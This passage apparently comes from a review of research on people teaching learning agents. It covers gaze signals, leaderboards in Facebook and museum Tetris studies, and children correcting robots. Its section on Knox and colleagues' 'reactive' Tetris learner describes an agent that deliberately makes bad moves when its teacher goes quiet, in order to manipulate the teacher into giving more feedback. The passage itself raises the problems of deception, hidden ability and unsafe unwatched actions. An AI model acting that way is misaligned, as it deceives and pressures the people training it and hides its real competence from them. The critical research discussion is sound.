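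Huang and colleagues then had 17 students teach the same task to a PR2, a full-sized robot that looked towards the bin it predicted the student would choose. Nine realised that its gaze showed what it had learned about the rule. They gave more examples from the outer ring and taught it better. The other eight thought it was looking at where the object had come from or nodding to show that it understood, and their teaching did not improve.

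However, the people who misread the gaze still said it helped them tell what the robot knew and when to stop. Like some of Simon's teachers, they drew the wrong conclusion from a gesture, but in their case the gesture made them feel better informed. Asking teachers whether a signal helped is therefore a poor substitute for checking what they taught.

Speed was not an effective signal. The PR2 turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed. Online, a character that varied its speed did not get significantly better teaching than one that moved at a constant speed, and people found it harder to know when to stop teaching it. Peng and colleagues' dog had an advantage because its pauses gave people more time to respond, whether or not they knew what the pauses meant.

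### Teaching a rule the learner cannot represent

Huang and colleagues also gave some of the online workers a character that could not take shape into account, so it could learn the rule for the inner ring but could never learn to match the outer objects to bins by shape. The signal gave people a more accurate idea of how badly the character was doing with the outer ring. Yet they gave significantly more examples with the signal than without it, rather than giving up sooner, and more of these examples came from the outer ring.

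The teachers' persistence was reasonable, since it had helped the character that merely began with the wrong belief. In both cases the teacher saw wrong guesses about outer objects, and only further teaching could show whether the character was able to learn. But the extra effort harmed the character that could not use shape, which performed significantly worse after teaching with the signal. Examples it could not explain by shape may have distorted what it had learned about distance.

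In simulations, Huang and colleagues tested a more sophisticated teacher that considered that the learner might be missing a feature. This teacher quickly worked out which feature was missing from the learner's guesses, and estimated the learner's ability almost perfectly. People might do the same if the learner told them which features it could use, or warned them when it kept making mistakes despite repeated examples.

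Without such a warning, the signal led people to teach more but may have made them less willing to teach in future. After seeing the character keep guessing wrong, they were significantly less happy about the idea of teaching it again.

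## Does competition between teachers keep them going?

Competition may keep people teaching after they have stopped caring how well their learner plays Tetris, because they may still care that a friend's learner plays better. A message about the friend's lead can also reach them after they have gone home, whereas they can see a graph, a question or a pause from the learner only while they are at the screen.

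### A leaderboard on Facebook

In their 2014 Facebook experiment, Li and colleagues had 85 people train Tetris learners through an app called Intelligent Tetris. In *Help the Facebook scientists*, the computer science magazine cs4fn invited readers to take part and bring their friends.

One group of teachers had the ordinary display, and a second also saw their learner's past scores. A third group saw the scores and a leaderboard that compared their learner with those of their Facebook friends and of everyone else using the app. The fourth group had the leaderboard and also received Facebook notifications, while away from the app, about how their learner compared with others.

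Both groups with a leaderboard trained for more time steps than the other two groups and gave feedback on more of them. Li and colleagues report significant differences between groups, but their first paper on the experiment shows the amounts only in plots, with scales from 10 to 100,000 time steps and from 1 to 10,000 steps with feedback. People varied widely, and the typical effect of a leaderboard is hard to estimate from the plots. The plots also don't show whether competing teachers gave feedback at a higher rate or only trained for longer.

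Learners whose teachers had a leaderboard also played better in tests without a teacher. The paper calls their performance "much better" but gives no significance test for the difference. Competition did not produce exceptional Tetris players, however. Average scores in all four groups stayed below 800 rows per game, while learners trained by people with the ordinary display in the earlier Tetris study averaged 927. This comparison is loose because the two studies recruited different people.

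Friends who compete influence each other, so their results are not independent. If one person trains all weekend and climbs the leaderboard, several friends may train more in response, and a standard statistical test would count each of them as separate evidence that leaderboards work.

### Who responded to the notifications?

The group with notifications had a higher mean training time than the group with only a leaderboard, but a lower median. The typical teacher therefore trained for less time, and a few enthusiasts pulled up the average. Five imaginary teachers in each group show how this can happen:

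| | Time steps trained by each teacher | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard only | 500; 1,000; 2,000; 3,000; 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Leaderboard and notifications | 300; 600; 1,000; 3,000; 15,000 | 1,000 | 3,980 |

The mean almost doubles because of one person. The other four trained no longer than their counterparts, and three of them trained less.

Notifications might have had opposite effects on different people, spurring on those near the top and irritating or discouraging the rest. But the pattern could also be due to chance. The correlations and p-values that Li and colleagues report imply that only about 20 people had the leaderboard alone and about 25 had both the leaderboard and notifications. Training times varied so much that one extra enthusiast in the group with notifications would be enough to raise its mean.

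Within the notified group, the number of notifications a person received was weakly correlated with how long they trained (r = 0.18, p = 0.39) and more strongly correlated with how many time steps they gave feedback on (r = 0.41, p = 0.04). These correlations are little evidence of cause, because someone who trains often may move up and down the rankings more and so receive more notifications, and someone who has lost interest may keep receiving them but ignore them.

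### Did the leaderboard hold people's attention?

The researchers estimated how often people looked at the leaderboard by counting how often they moved the mouse over its tabs. More than half did so at least once. The count correlated strongly with training time, at r = 0.60 in the group with only a leaderboard and r = 0.89 in the group with notifications.

Long sessions would produce this correlation even if the leaderboard didn't keep people training. A person who spends five hours in an app has more chances to look at its leaderboard, or to move the mouse over it by accident, than a person who spends five minutes. Looks per hour would have been a better measure.

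A single enthusiast can also create a correlation this strong. Suppose 24 teachers average 1,000 time steps and five looks at the leaderboard, with standard deviations of 500 steps and three looks, and the two measures are uncorrelated. Adding one person who trained for 20,000 steps and looked 60 times raises the correlation from zero to 0.96. The means and medians suggest that the notified group included a few very persistent people, so its correlation of 0.89 deserves particular caution.

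Teachers who looked at the leaderboard more often also tended to end up with better learners (r = 0.72 and 0.67). They may have taught better because they were competing, or may have checked the rankings more because they were winning. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence than any of these correlations, because the researchers decided who saw a leaderboard, while the teachers decided how often to look at it.

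### Did notifications improve the learners?

Accounts of the same experiment disagree on this point. After the first paper, the researchers published a longer conference paper, *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), and then a journal article, *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017).

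| Account | Effect of adding notifications on training | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Higher mean time, lower median | No further improvement, for unknown reasons |
| October 2014 | More people trained for longer | No further improvement, perhaps because some teachers had a different aim |
| Journal article | More people trained for longer | Further improvement |

All three describe 85 participants, so new data are unlikely to explain the change, but the analysis did change. The October paper suggested that some teachers had trained "a more complex behavior" that suited a different way of scoring the game. The journal article then evaluated the learners under a second scoring rule that teachers might have been trying to maximise, and found that notifications kept people training towards policies that did better under it.

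In Tetris, a likely example of such a behaviour is clearing several rows at once, which many versions of the game reward heavily. In one well-known version, clearing four rows one at a time on the first level earns 160 points, while clearing them together earns 1,200. The research version counted rows, so both would score the same. A teacher who wanted four-row clears would have to let the stack grow tall while waiting for the right piece. The learner would then lose more games early and clear fewer rows, even though it was doing what its teacher wanted.

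This explanation is sensible, but the researchers arrived at it after the original measure had shown no benefit. When several scoring rules are possible, one may favour the notified group by chance. The researchers could have settled which rule to use by asking teachers at the start what they wanted the learner to do.

The journal abstract also states more generally that notifications improve learning, though the improvement may have been small. In a copy of the abstract hosted by the University of Oxford, Li and colleagues follow this claim with the words "%though the effect is minor". In LaTeX, a typesetting system that many scientists use, a percent sign hides the rest of a line from the printed page, so the qualification seems to be draft text that someone hid and the website displayed by accident.

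### Families side by side

At the NEMO museum, the competitors were relatives and friends in the same room. The leaderboard showed the first name, latest score and rank of everyone in the group. Li and colleagues analysed the results several times and reached different conclusions.

In the first analysis, from 2015, Li and colleagues reported that visitors with a leaderboard gave slightly more feedback than those without (p = 0.05). The difference was weaker among visitors who had been told that their facial expressions would count (p = 0.15). The effect sizes, r = 0.10 and r = 0.06, match one-sided tests, so two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values. With an effect size of 0.10, a randomly chosen visitor with a leaderboard would have given more feedback than a randomly chosen visitor without one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the leaderboard had no effect.

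The 2020 article describes the difference as a non-significant trend in the first 1,000 time steps. By either account, a leaderboard did very little to increase feedback.

The results for the learners changed in the opposite direction. In 2015, the improvement in final scores was far from significant (p = 0.30 and 0.21). In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) reported that competition significantly improved learning (p = 0.035) and helped the best teachers most (p = 0.01).

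The later result depends on how Li and colleagues grouped the learners. Finishing a level adds far more to a learner's score than anything else, so final scores fall into three clusters, one for each level. They sorted the learners by the highest level they usually reached in tests, then compared learners with and without competing teachers both across and within these clusters. Comparing within clusters removes the large gaps between levels, which makes small differences easier to detect.

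But this defines "the best teachers" by how well their learners ended up doing, which competition may have affected. Suppose that without a leaderboard, four learners reach the top level and score 205, 205, 225 and 225, an average of 215. If competition distracts the teachers of the two weaker learners, and those learners no longer reach the top level, the average there rises to 225. Competition then seems to have helped the best teachers, although no learner has improved and two have got worse. Sorting people by something measured before they saw the leaderboard, such as their experience with video games, would avoid this problem.

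There were also fewer independent cases than visitors. The leaderboard listed everyone in a group, so whole families must have competed or not competed together. The 289 competing visitors in the analysis would make up only about 72 full groups of four, and one boisterous family could affect four results at once.

Competition had a clearer effect on people's faces. Li and colleagues measured facial movement in the second before and after each key press and found more of it, across almost the whole face, in visitors with a leaderboard. A program that guessed from a visitor's face whether a key press meant approval or disapproval was right 73 percent of the time for visitors with a leaderboard and 66 percent for those without. Among visitors who had been told to use their expressions, it was right 78 percent of the time with a leaderboard and 70 percent without. Visitors apparently cared about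 beating their relatives, even though they didn't press the keys much more often, but some of the extra expression may have been annoyance at losing.

### Teaching for rank

The museum leaderboard used only the score from each learner's latest game, because the researchers wanted people's ranks to rise and fall. That probably made it more exciting, but it also made rank a poor measure of how well someone had taught. Mario can do well in one game by luck and badly in the next with much the same policy. A teacher who judges their methods by rank may drop a good approach after one unlucky game.

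Being in the lead can also give a visitor a reason to stop teaching, because further feedback might improve Mario but might also make a winning policy worse. Visitors could freeze the policy by pressing the space bar. A leader who did so would seem disengaged if engagement were measured by the amount of feedback, despite being very interested in the result. Li and colleagues do not report whether leaders used the space bar more than others.

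Competition can also discourage people from teaching things the score doesn't measure. A visitor teaching Mario to collect mushrooms that earn no points would fall down the leaderboard and might give up. This pressure keeps people on task if the score reflects what everyone wants. But if a household robot's score measured only how fast it cleaned, the pressure would discourage people from teaching it to be quiet or to leave a child's half-built toy castle alone. The Facebook results suggest that competition doesn't always have this effect, since some teachers there seem to have pursued their own idea of good play anyway.

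Ranking people may also make them less willing to help each other. In an experiment with 112 students and 28 managers, feedback about rank led to destructive competition, while feedback about individual or group performance encouraged cooperation (summarised in IESE's *Feedback matters*, 2020). Woike and Hafenbrädl (2020) emphasise in *Rivals without a cause* that this happened even though people's incentives were aligned. Their participants were not teaching robots, but people who teach the same robot also share an interest in its success, and they would have more to lose from rivalry than museum visitors who each teach their own learner. A family could instead see one joint score, which would keep the game without ranking its members.

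### Does the interest outlast the novelty?

A fifteen-minute museum session is too short to show whether people would still care about a leaderboard a month later. Competing visitors seemed to give slightly more feedback in the first 1,000 of the 2,800 time steps plotted, so even that advantage may have been brief. Facebook users could return as often as they liked, but total training time does not distinguish someone who trained every evening for two weeks from someone who trained for one weekend and then stopped.

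Newer experiments have used other features of games, such as teaching scores in the 2025 puzzle study and rounds in the British classroom study, but both studies limited how long people could teach.

In a better test, families would train a robot at home for two months with a leaderboard, and researchers would then hide the leaderboard from a randomly chosen half of them. If those families kept teaching as much as the others, the leaderboard would no longer be what kept them going. The researchers would need to count return visits as well as minutes spent teaching, and report medians as well as means, because one very competitive person could raise the mean.

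## Should a learner make mistakes on purpose to win back attention?

A leaderboard works only if the teacher has rivals. A learner with a single teacher might get more feedback by playing badly whenever the teacher stops responding, much as some children misbehave when an adult stops watching. According to research that Knox and colleagues review, preschool children who often misbehave get more attention from their teachers than children who rarely do. But the attention might encourage the misbehaviour rather than result from it. Researchers can hardly test this by assigning children at random to disrupt a class, but they can run a similar experiment with a Tetris program that plays badly on purpose.

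### Three Tetris learners

Knox and colleagues did this in 2012, in the second of their Tetris experiments. They predicted that a learner that "misbehaved" when feedback dropped would get its teacher to press the keys more often, and that the extra feedback would make it a better player. Misbehaving meant choosing a placement that the learner itself predicted to be worse than another. Each student trained one of three learners, assigned at random:

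- The greedy learner (19 people) always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback.
- The reactive learner (30 people) tended to choose worse placements when its teacher's feedback became less frequent.
- The matched learner (30 people) also chose worse placements at times, but it followed the feedback of a different student, who had trained a reactive learner. If that student had paused at step 200, the matched learner was likely to play badly at step 200, whatever its own teacher was doing.

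The reactive and matched learners ranked all possible placements by predicted feedback and picked out five: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down the list, the one in the middle and the worst. They then chose one of the five at random, with low-ranked placements generally becoming more likely to be chosen as feedback became rarer.

The experiment needed the matched group because the reactive learner makes more bad placements than the greedy one and makes them just after its teacher goes quiet. If its teachers pressed more keys, they might only be responding to the bad play, whatever its timing. The matched learner has similar lapses at times unrelated to its own teacher's pauses, so comparing it with the greedy learner shows the effect of playing worse. Comparing the matched and reactive learners shows whether the timing matters. Only the reactive learner's teacher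 can stop the bad play by pressing a key.

Knox and colleagues argue that the reactive learner's bad placements shouldn't be called "exploration", because their purpose is to change what the teacher does, even though the learner may discover something from them. Researchers usually use the term for any action that is not greedy, meaning that the learner tries something to find out how good it is.

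### One missed key press

The program measured recent feedback with two running totals, a and b, which both start at zero. After every time step it updates them:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the teacher gave feedback, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

The recency-weighted frequency is a/b. If a teacher gives feedback on three steps, skips two and then responds again, it changes like this:

| Time step | Feedback? | a | b | a/b |
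|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 4 | No | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | No | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

One skipped step lowers the value from 1 to about 0.2, and one response brings it most of the way back. The latest step accounts for about 80 percent of the value and the step before it for 16 percent. The learner therefore reacts to single pauses and treats a teacher who pauses briefly the same as one who is losing interest. If 0.95 replaced 0.2, a long-attentive teacher would have to skip 14 steps in a row before the value fell below a half.

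A fast reaction might help teachers connect their silence with the bad placement that follows. But it also penalises people who give feedback selectively. If someone responded to every second placement, the value would swing between 0.83 and 0.17, and bad play would be likely after each pause. A student could follow this experiment's looser instructions perfectly and still trigger the misbehaviour.

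### Did the teachers press more keys?

Over all 79 students, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. Contrary to the prediction, greedy learners cleared more rows than reactive learners (p = 0.015) and matched learners (p = 0.024), who did not differ significantly from each other. All the saved policies played greedily in these tests, so the other two groups scored lower because they had learned less, not because they were still making mistakes on purpose.

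Knox and colleagues then repeated the analysis with successful teachers only, reasoning that a learner can't visibly misbehave if even its best placement looks bad. They applied the 10-row standard described earlier, and when they removed someone from the reactive or matched group, they also removed that person's partner in the other group. This left 10 people with reactive learners, 16 with greedy learners and 10 with matched learners.

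In this smaller sample, teachers of reactive learners gave feedback more often than teachers of greedy learners from the third block of 80 steps onwards (p < 0.1). In a second analysis, the two groups' confidence intervals overlapped slightly, with an upper limit of 0.83 for the greedy group and a lower limit of 0.82 for the reactive group. Knox and colleagues expected the result to be stronger with more participants. The reactive group also gave more feedback than the matched group. This is the comparison that would show whether timing matters, but Knox and colleagues report no test of it.

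Keeping only the successful teachers could have produced the difference by itself. Every removed pair included at least one learner that missed the standard, so at least 20 of the 60 reactive and matched learners missed it, compared with three of the 19 greedy ones. Suppose that in every group, half of the teachers respond to 90 percent of placements and half to 60 percent. Greedy learners meet the standard with both kinds of teacher, so none are removed and their group averages 75 percent. Reactive learners with the less active teachers misbehave so often that they never meet the standard, and the researchers remove them. The remaining reactive group averages 90 percent, even though misbehaviour has not made anyone give more feedback. Knox and colleagues recognised that the selection biased the comparison of performance, but considered it justified for studying feedback.

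The analysis had already excluded nine people for barely responding, of whom five had matched learners, three had reactive learners and one had a greedy learner. These are the people a learner most needs to win back, so the exclusion left out some of the most likely failures. The confidence limits suggest that the successful teachers of reactive learners responded to more than four in five placements, which left little lost attention to regain.

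Later papers leave out these complications. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, write that "forcing the learner to make mistakes can increase the rate of feedback". Li and colleagues, including Knox, write in a 2015 Tetris article that such a learner can induce people "to give more feedback but with lower performance". The lower performance is better supported than the increase in feedback. The 2012 paper itself encourages the stronger claim, because its introduction and conclusion present misbehaviour as a technique that increases feedback.

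### Why did the misbehaving learners learn less?

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations. The learners may have collected less useful examples, or their teachers may have given worse feedback.

Feedback on bad placements helps a learner tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, but to play well it has to tell the best few apart. Under TAMER's update rule, a deliberate mistake can teach the learner very little. If the learner predicts feedback of −0.9 for a placement, makes it and gets −1, the error is only −0.1 and its predictions barely change. If it makes the placement it rates highest, expecting +0.5, and gets −1, the error is −1.5, so the correction is 15 times as large.

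Extra examples of bad play might do harm, because the Tetris learner predicts feedback with a weighted sum of features. Suppose a teacher gives +1 to placements that create no holes and −1 to placements that create any. A straight line fitted to equal numbers of placements with no holes and one hole predicts feedback 2 points higher for no holes than for one. If the learner also makes as many placements with six holes, which get −1 too, that gap in the best-fitting line shrinks to 0.23. A learner that also considers stack height could then create a hole to keep the stack slightly lower.

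The other explanation is that misbehaviour frustrated people and made their feedback less accurate. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), some people laughed at a laundry robot's mistakes, got frustrated or blamed themselves. Some spoke louder, repeated their instructions or explained the error. When the robot threw clothing at one person instead of into a basket, the person laughed and told it, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket". That person was teaching attentively, but if people could give feedback only by pressing one key to approve or another to disapprove, the robot would receive only a disapproval. Someone who blamed themselves might not press a key at all.

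Knox and colleagues suggested a way to separate the explanations. Researchers would keep the placements on which each learner had received feedback, but replace the students' labels with labels from one fixed function, such as the predictions of a well-trained learner. They would then train new learners on the relabelled data. If the greedy group still performed better, its placements must have been more useful. If the gap disappeared, feedback quality would be the likelier cause. The test would need only the original recordings and no new participants, but the paper does not report a result for it.

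### Children who teach robots that err

Education researchers make robots err for a different reason. Children can learn a subject by teaching it, but a robot that already knows everything gives them little to teach. Several experiments have therefore scripted the robot's mistakes, which gives better evidence on whether errors prompt more teaching.

In *Teaching social robots* (2025), 114 children aged 8 to 11 taught a humanoid robot called Beta where different kinds of aliens lived. A hidden researcher controlled its answers. For some children, Beta made no mistakes. For others, it made the mistakes expected of a beginner, getting new material wrong and taught material right. For a third group, it got new material right but then made mistakes on what it had already been taught or could have worked out.

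| Beta's mistakes | Teaching acts per opportunity | Child's own test score (out of 8) | Child's rating of Beta's learning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 4.43 | 3.80 |
| On new material | 1.78 | 4.69 | 3.92 |
| On taught material | 1.72 | 5.87 | 3.43 |

Both kinds of mistake drew about a third more teaching than perfect answers, and both differences were significant. This is much stronger evidence than the Tetris result, and it fits what Huang and colleagues found when adults watched a robot arm make errors. But the mistakes increased how much children taught at a time more than how often they taught. If a child said "no", gave the right answer and explained the rule, that counted as three acts of teaching, and a correct answer seldom calls for all three. Most children taught Beta something even after correct answers (87 percent, compared with 92 percent after mistakes), perhaps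 because the researcher paused after each answer to let them.

A reactive TAMER learner would make the third kind of mistake, since it performs badly on things it has already learned. Children who taught that version of Beta learned the most themselves, and their extra teaching did not explain the advantage. The researchers suspect that the odd pattern of mistakes made the children curious. But these children also thought their Beta had learned less, compared with children whose Beta made ordinary beginner's mistakes. That trade-off suits a classroom, where the aim is for the child to learn, but not someone training a robot to do a job.

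Obvious mistakes may not hold attention either. Ceranic (2025), in *It's To, Not Too!*, had 27 children aged 6 to 8 correct a robot as it read them a story. Depending on the group, the robot made 12 subtle mistakes, 12 obvious ones or none. On a scale where higher scores meant more signs of inattention, children averaged 3.7 with subtle mistakes, 4.9 with none and 6.3 with obvious ones. The difference between the subtle and obvious groups was significant (p = 0.043), but the difference across all three groups was not (p = 0.10). Children who heard subtle mistakes also seemed less sure of themselves. Ceranic scored the videos alone, knowing what the study was about, and the groups had only eight to ten children each.

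Some children in the group without deliberate mistakes corrected the robot anyway, often because of how it pronounced a word. The obvious errors annoyed other children, one of whom told the robot, "Yes you made a mistake, and you did not even hear me". Reading scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but the study was far too small to rule out a difference.

In *Affect of Robot's Competencies on Children's Perception* (2017), a long-term school study, children corrected letters that a robot had written. Their social relationship with the robot was much the same whether or not its writing improved. However, a child who gets on with a robot may still not want to keep teaching it.

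Scripted errors may also be unnecessary early in training, when a learner still makes real ones. The classroom robot that Tarakli and colleagues trained with TAMER started by choosing answers at random, so it made many genuine mistakes at first and fewer as the children taught it. Children who taught it remembered more French than children who practised alone on a tablet. The difficulty arises later in training, when the learner makes few mistakes.

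### When errors drive teachers away

Frequent errors can make people correct a robot less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75 percent of its 64 attempts for half of the people and in 25 percent for the other half.

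Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to withhold a necessary correction from the worse robot (p < 0.0001) and to give the better one corrections it did not need (p = 0.017). They had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss some of its errors. Tiredness may explain some of this, because the worse robot needed correcting 48 times and the better one only 16. Either way, a learner that responds to silence with frequent mistakes could end up with a teacher who doesn't correct them. An occasional mistake by a competent robot seems more likely to get a response.

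Even one mistake can reduce people's trust in a robot. In *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues hypothesised that people might overlook small mistakes by a household robot they had taught themselves. *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* (Aliasghari, 2021) describes an experiment that gave 139 people the experience of teaching robots to prepare food. Their opinion of the robots rose as the robots improved. Larger errors damaged trust more than smaller ones, but even a small error could significantly reduce it. The study was designed around robots that had already clearly improved, which is also when a reactive learner's deliberate mistakes would be most noticeable.

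Teachers may also lose confidence in themselves. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hedlund and colleagues in which an incompetent robot lowered people's trust both in it and in their own teaching. A teacher who takes a staged mistake as proof that their lessons have failed has a new reason to give up. The effects on trust are less consistent with children. *What Thats Not a Chair!*, a study of robots that gave children wrong information, found some possible discrepancies with earlier work on how children trust people and puppets.

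According to research that Ceranic reviews, harmless errors can make people smile, laugh and like a robot more, while severe ones reduce trust. People can like a robot that makes mistakes without trusting it to work unsupervised.

### Is it safe, and is it fair to the teacher?

The worst a bad placement in Tetris can do is lose the game. The reactive learner's five options always included the worst placement it could find, and a physical robot's equivalent might be to drop a knife or swing an arm into someone. The learner also takes its riskiest actions just after the teacher goes quiet, when nobody may be watching. The cup-pushing robot described earlier, by contrast, tried new actions only while a person was paying attention. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose robot failed by design, an experimenter watched by webcam with an emergency stop button within reach.

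If the teacher has left, the recency-weighted frequency of feedback stays near zero, so the learner keeps playing badly for as long as it runs, while an ordinary TAMER learner would go on playing as well as it could. A safer version would misbehave only when it had detected that someone was there, choose only from harmless actions, and stop after a few attempts that drew no feedback.

A learner that makes mistakes on purpose to win back attention still could not tell a distracted teacher from a satisfied one, so it would also make mistakes when the teacher had gone silent because the job was finished. Knox and colleagues suggest that bad play may work as a punishment for inattention, especially for people who care how well their learner does. A satisfied teacher would then be punished for teaching well. The mistakes would also hide the learner's real ability, which the teacher needs to know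 to decide when to stop.

Knox and colleagues call deceiving teachers for the sake of performance "an ethically questionable trade-off", and were glad that their experiment on teachers and critics gave no reason to mislead people about their role. They also write that a learner able to manipulate its teacher "should not necessarily use that power", because the extra training takes effort from the person. One alternative they mention is a learner that calls on its teacher only when it lacks confidence in its own decisions.

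Research participants learn the truth afterwards, but a family that buys a household robot gets no debriefing. Wang and colleagues told people that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. Its movements were actually scripted, and everyone got the full payment and an explanation at the end. Ceranic also told the children after the session that they, not the robot, had been tested.

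The manufacturer could tell people in advance that the robot makes small mistakes to prompt feedback. People would then not be deceived, but the mistakes might lose their effect if people no longer believed the robot needed help. A robot that is really stuck can also show it. Knox and colleagues describe earlier work by Nicolescu and Mataric in which a robot that had failed at a task kept repeating the attempt until someone helped. If the only problem is that the teacher has gone quiet, the robot can ask, as the one in the British classroom did.
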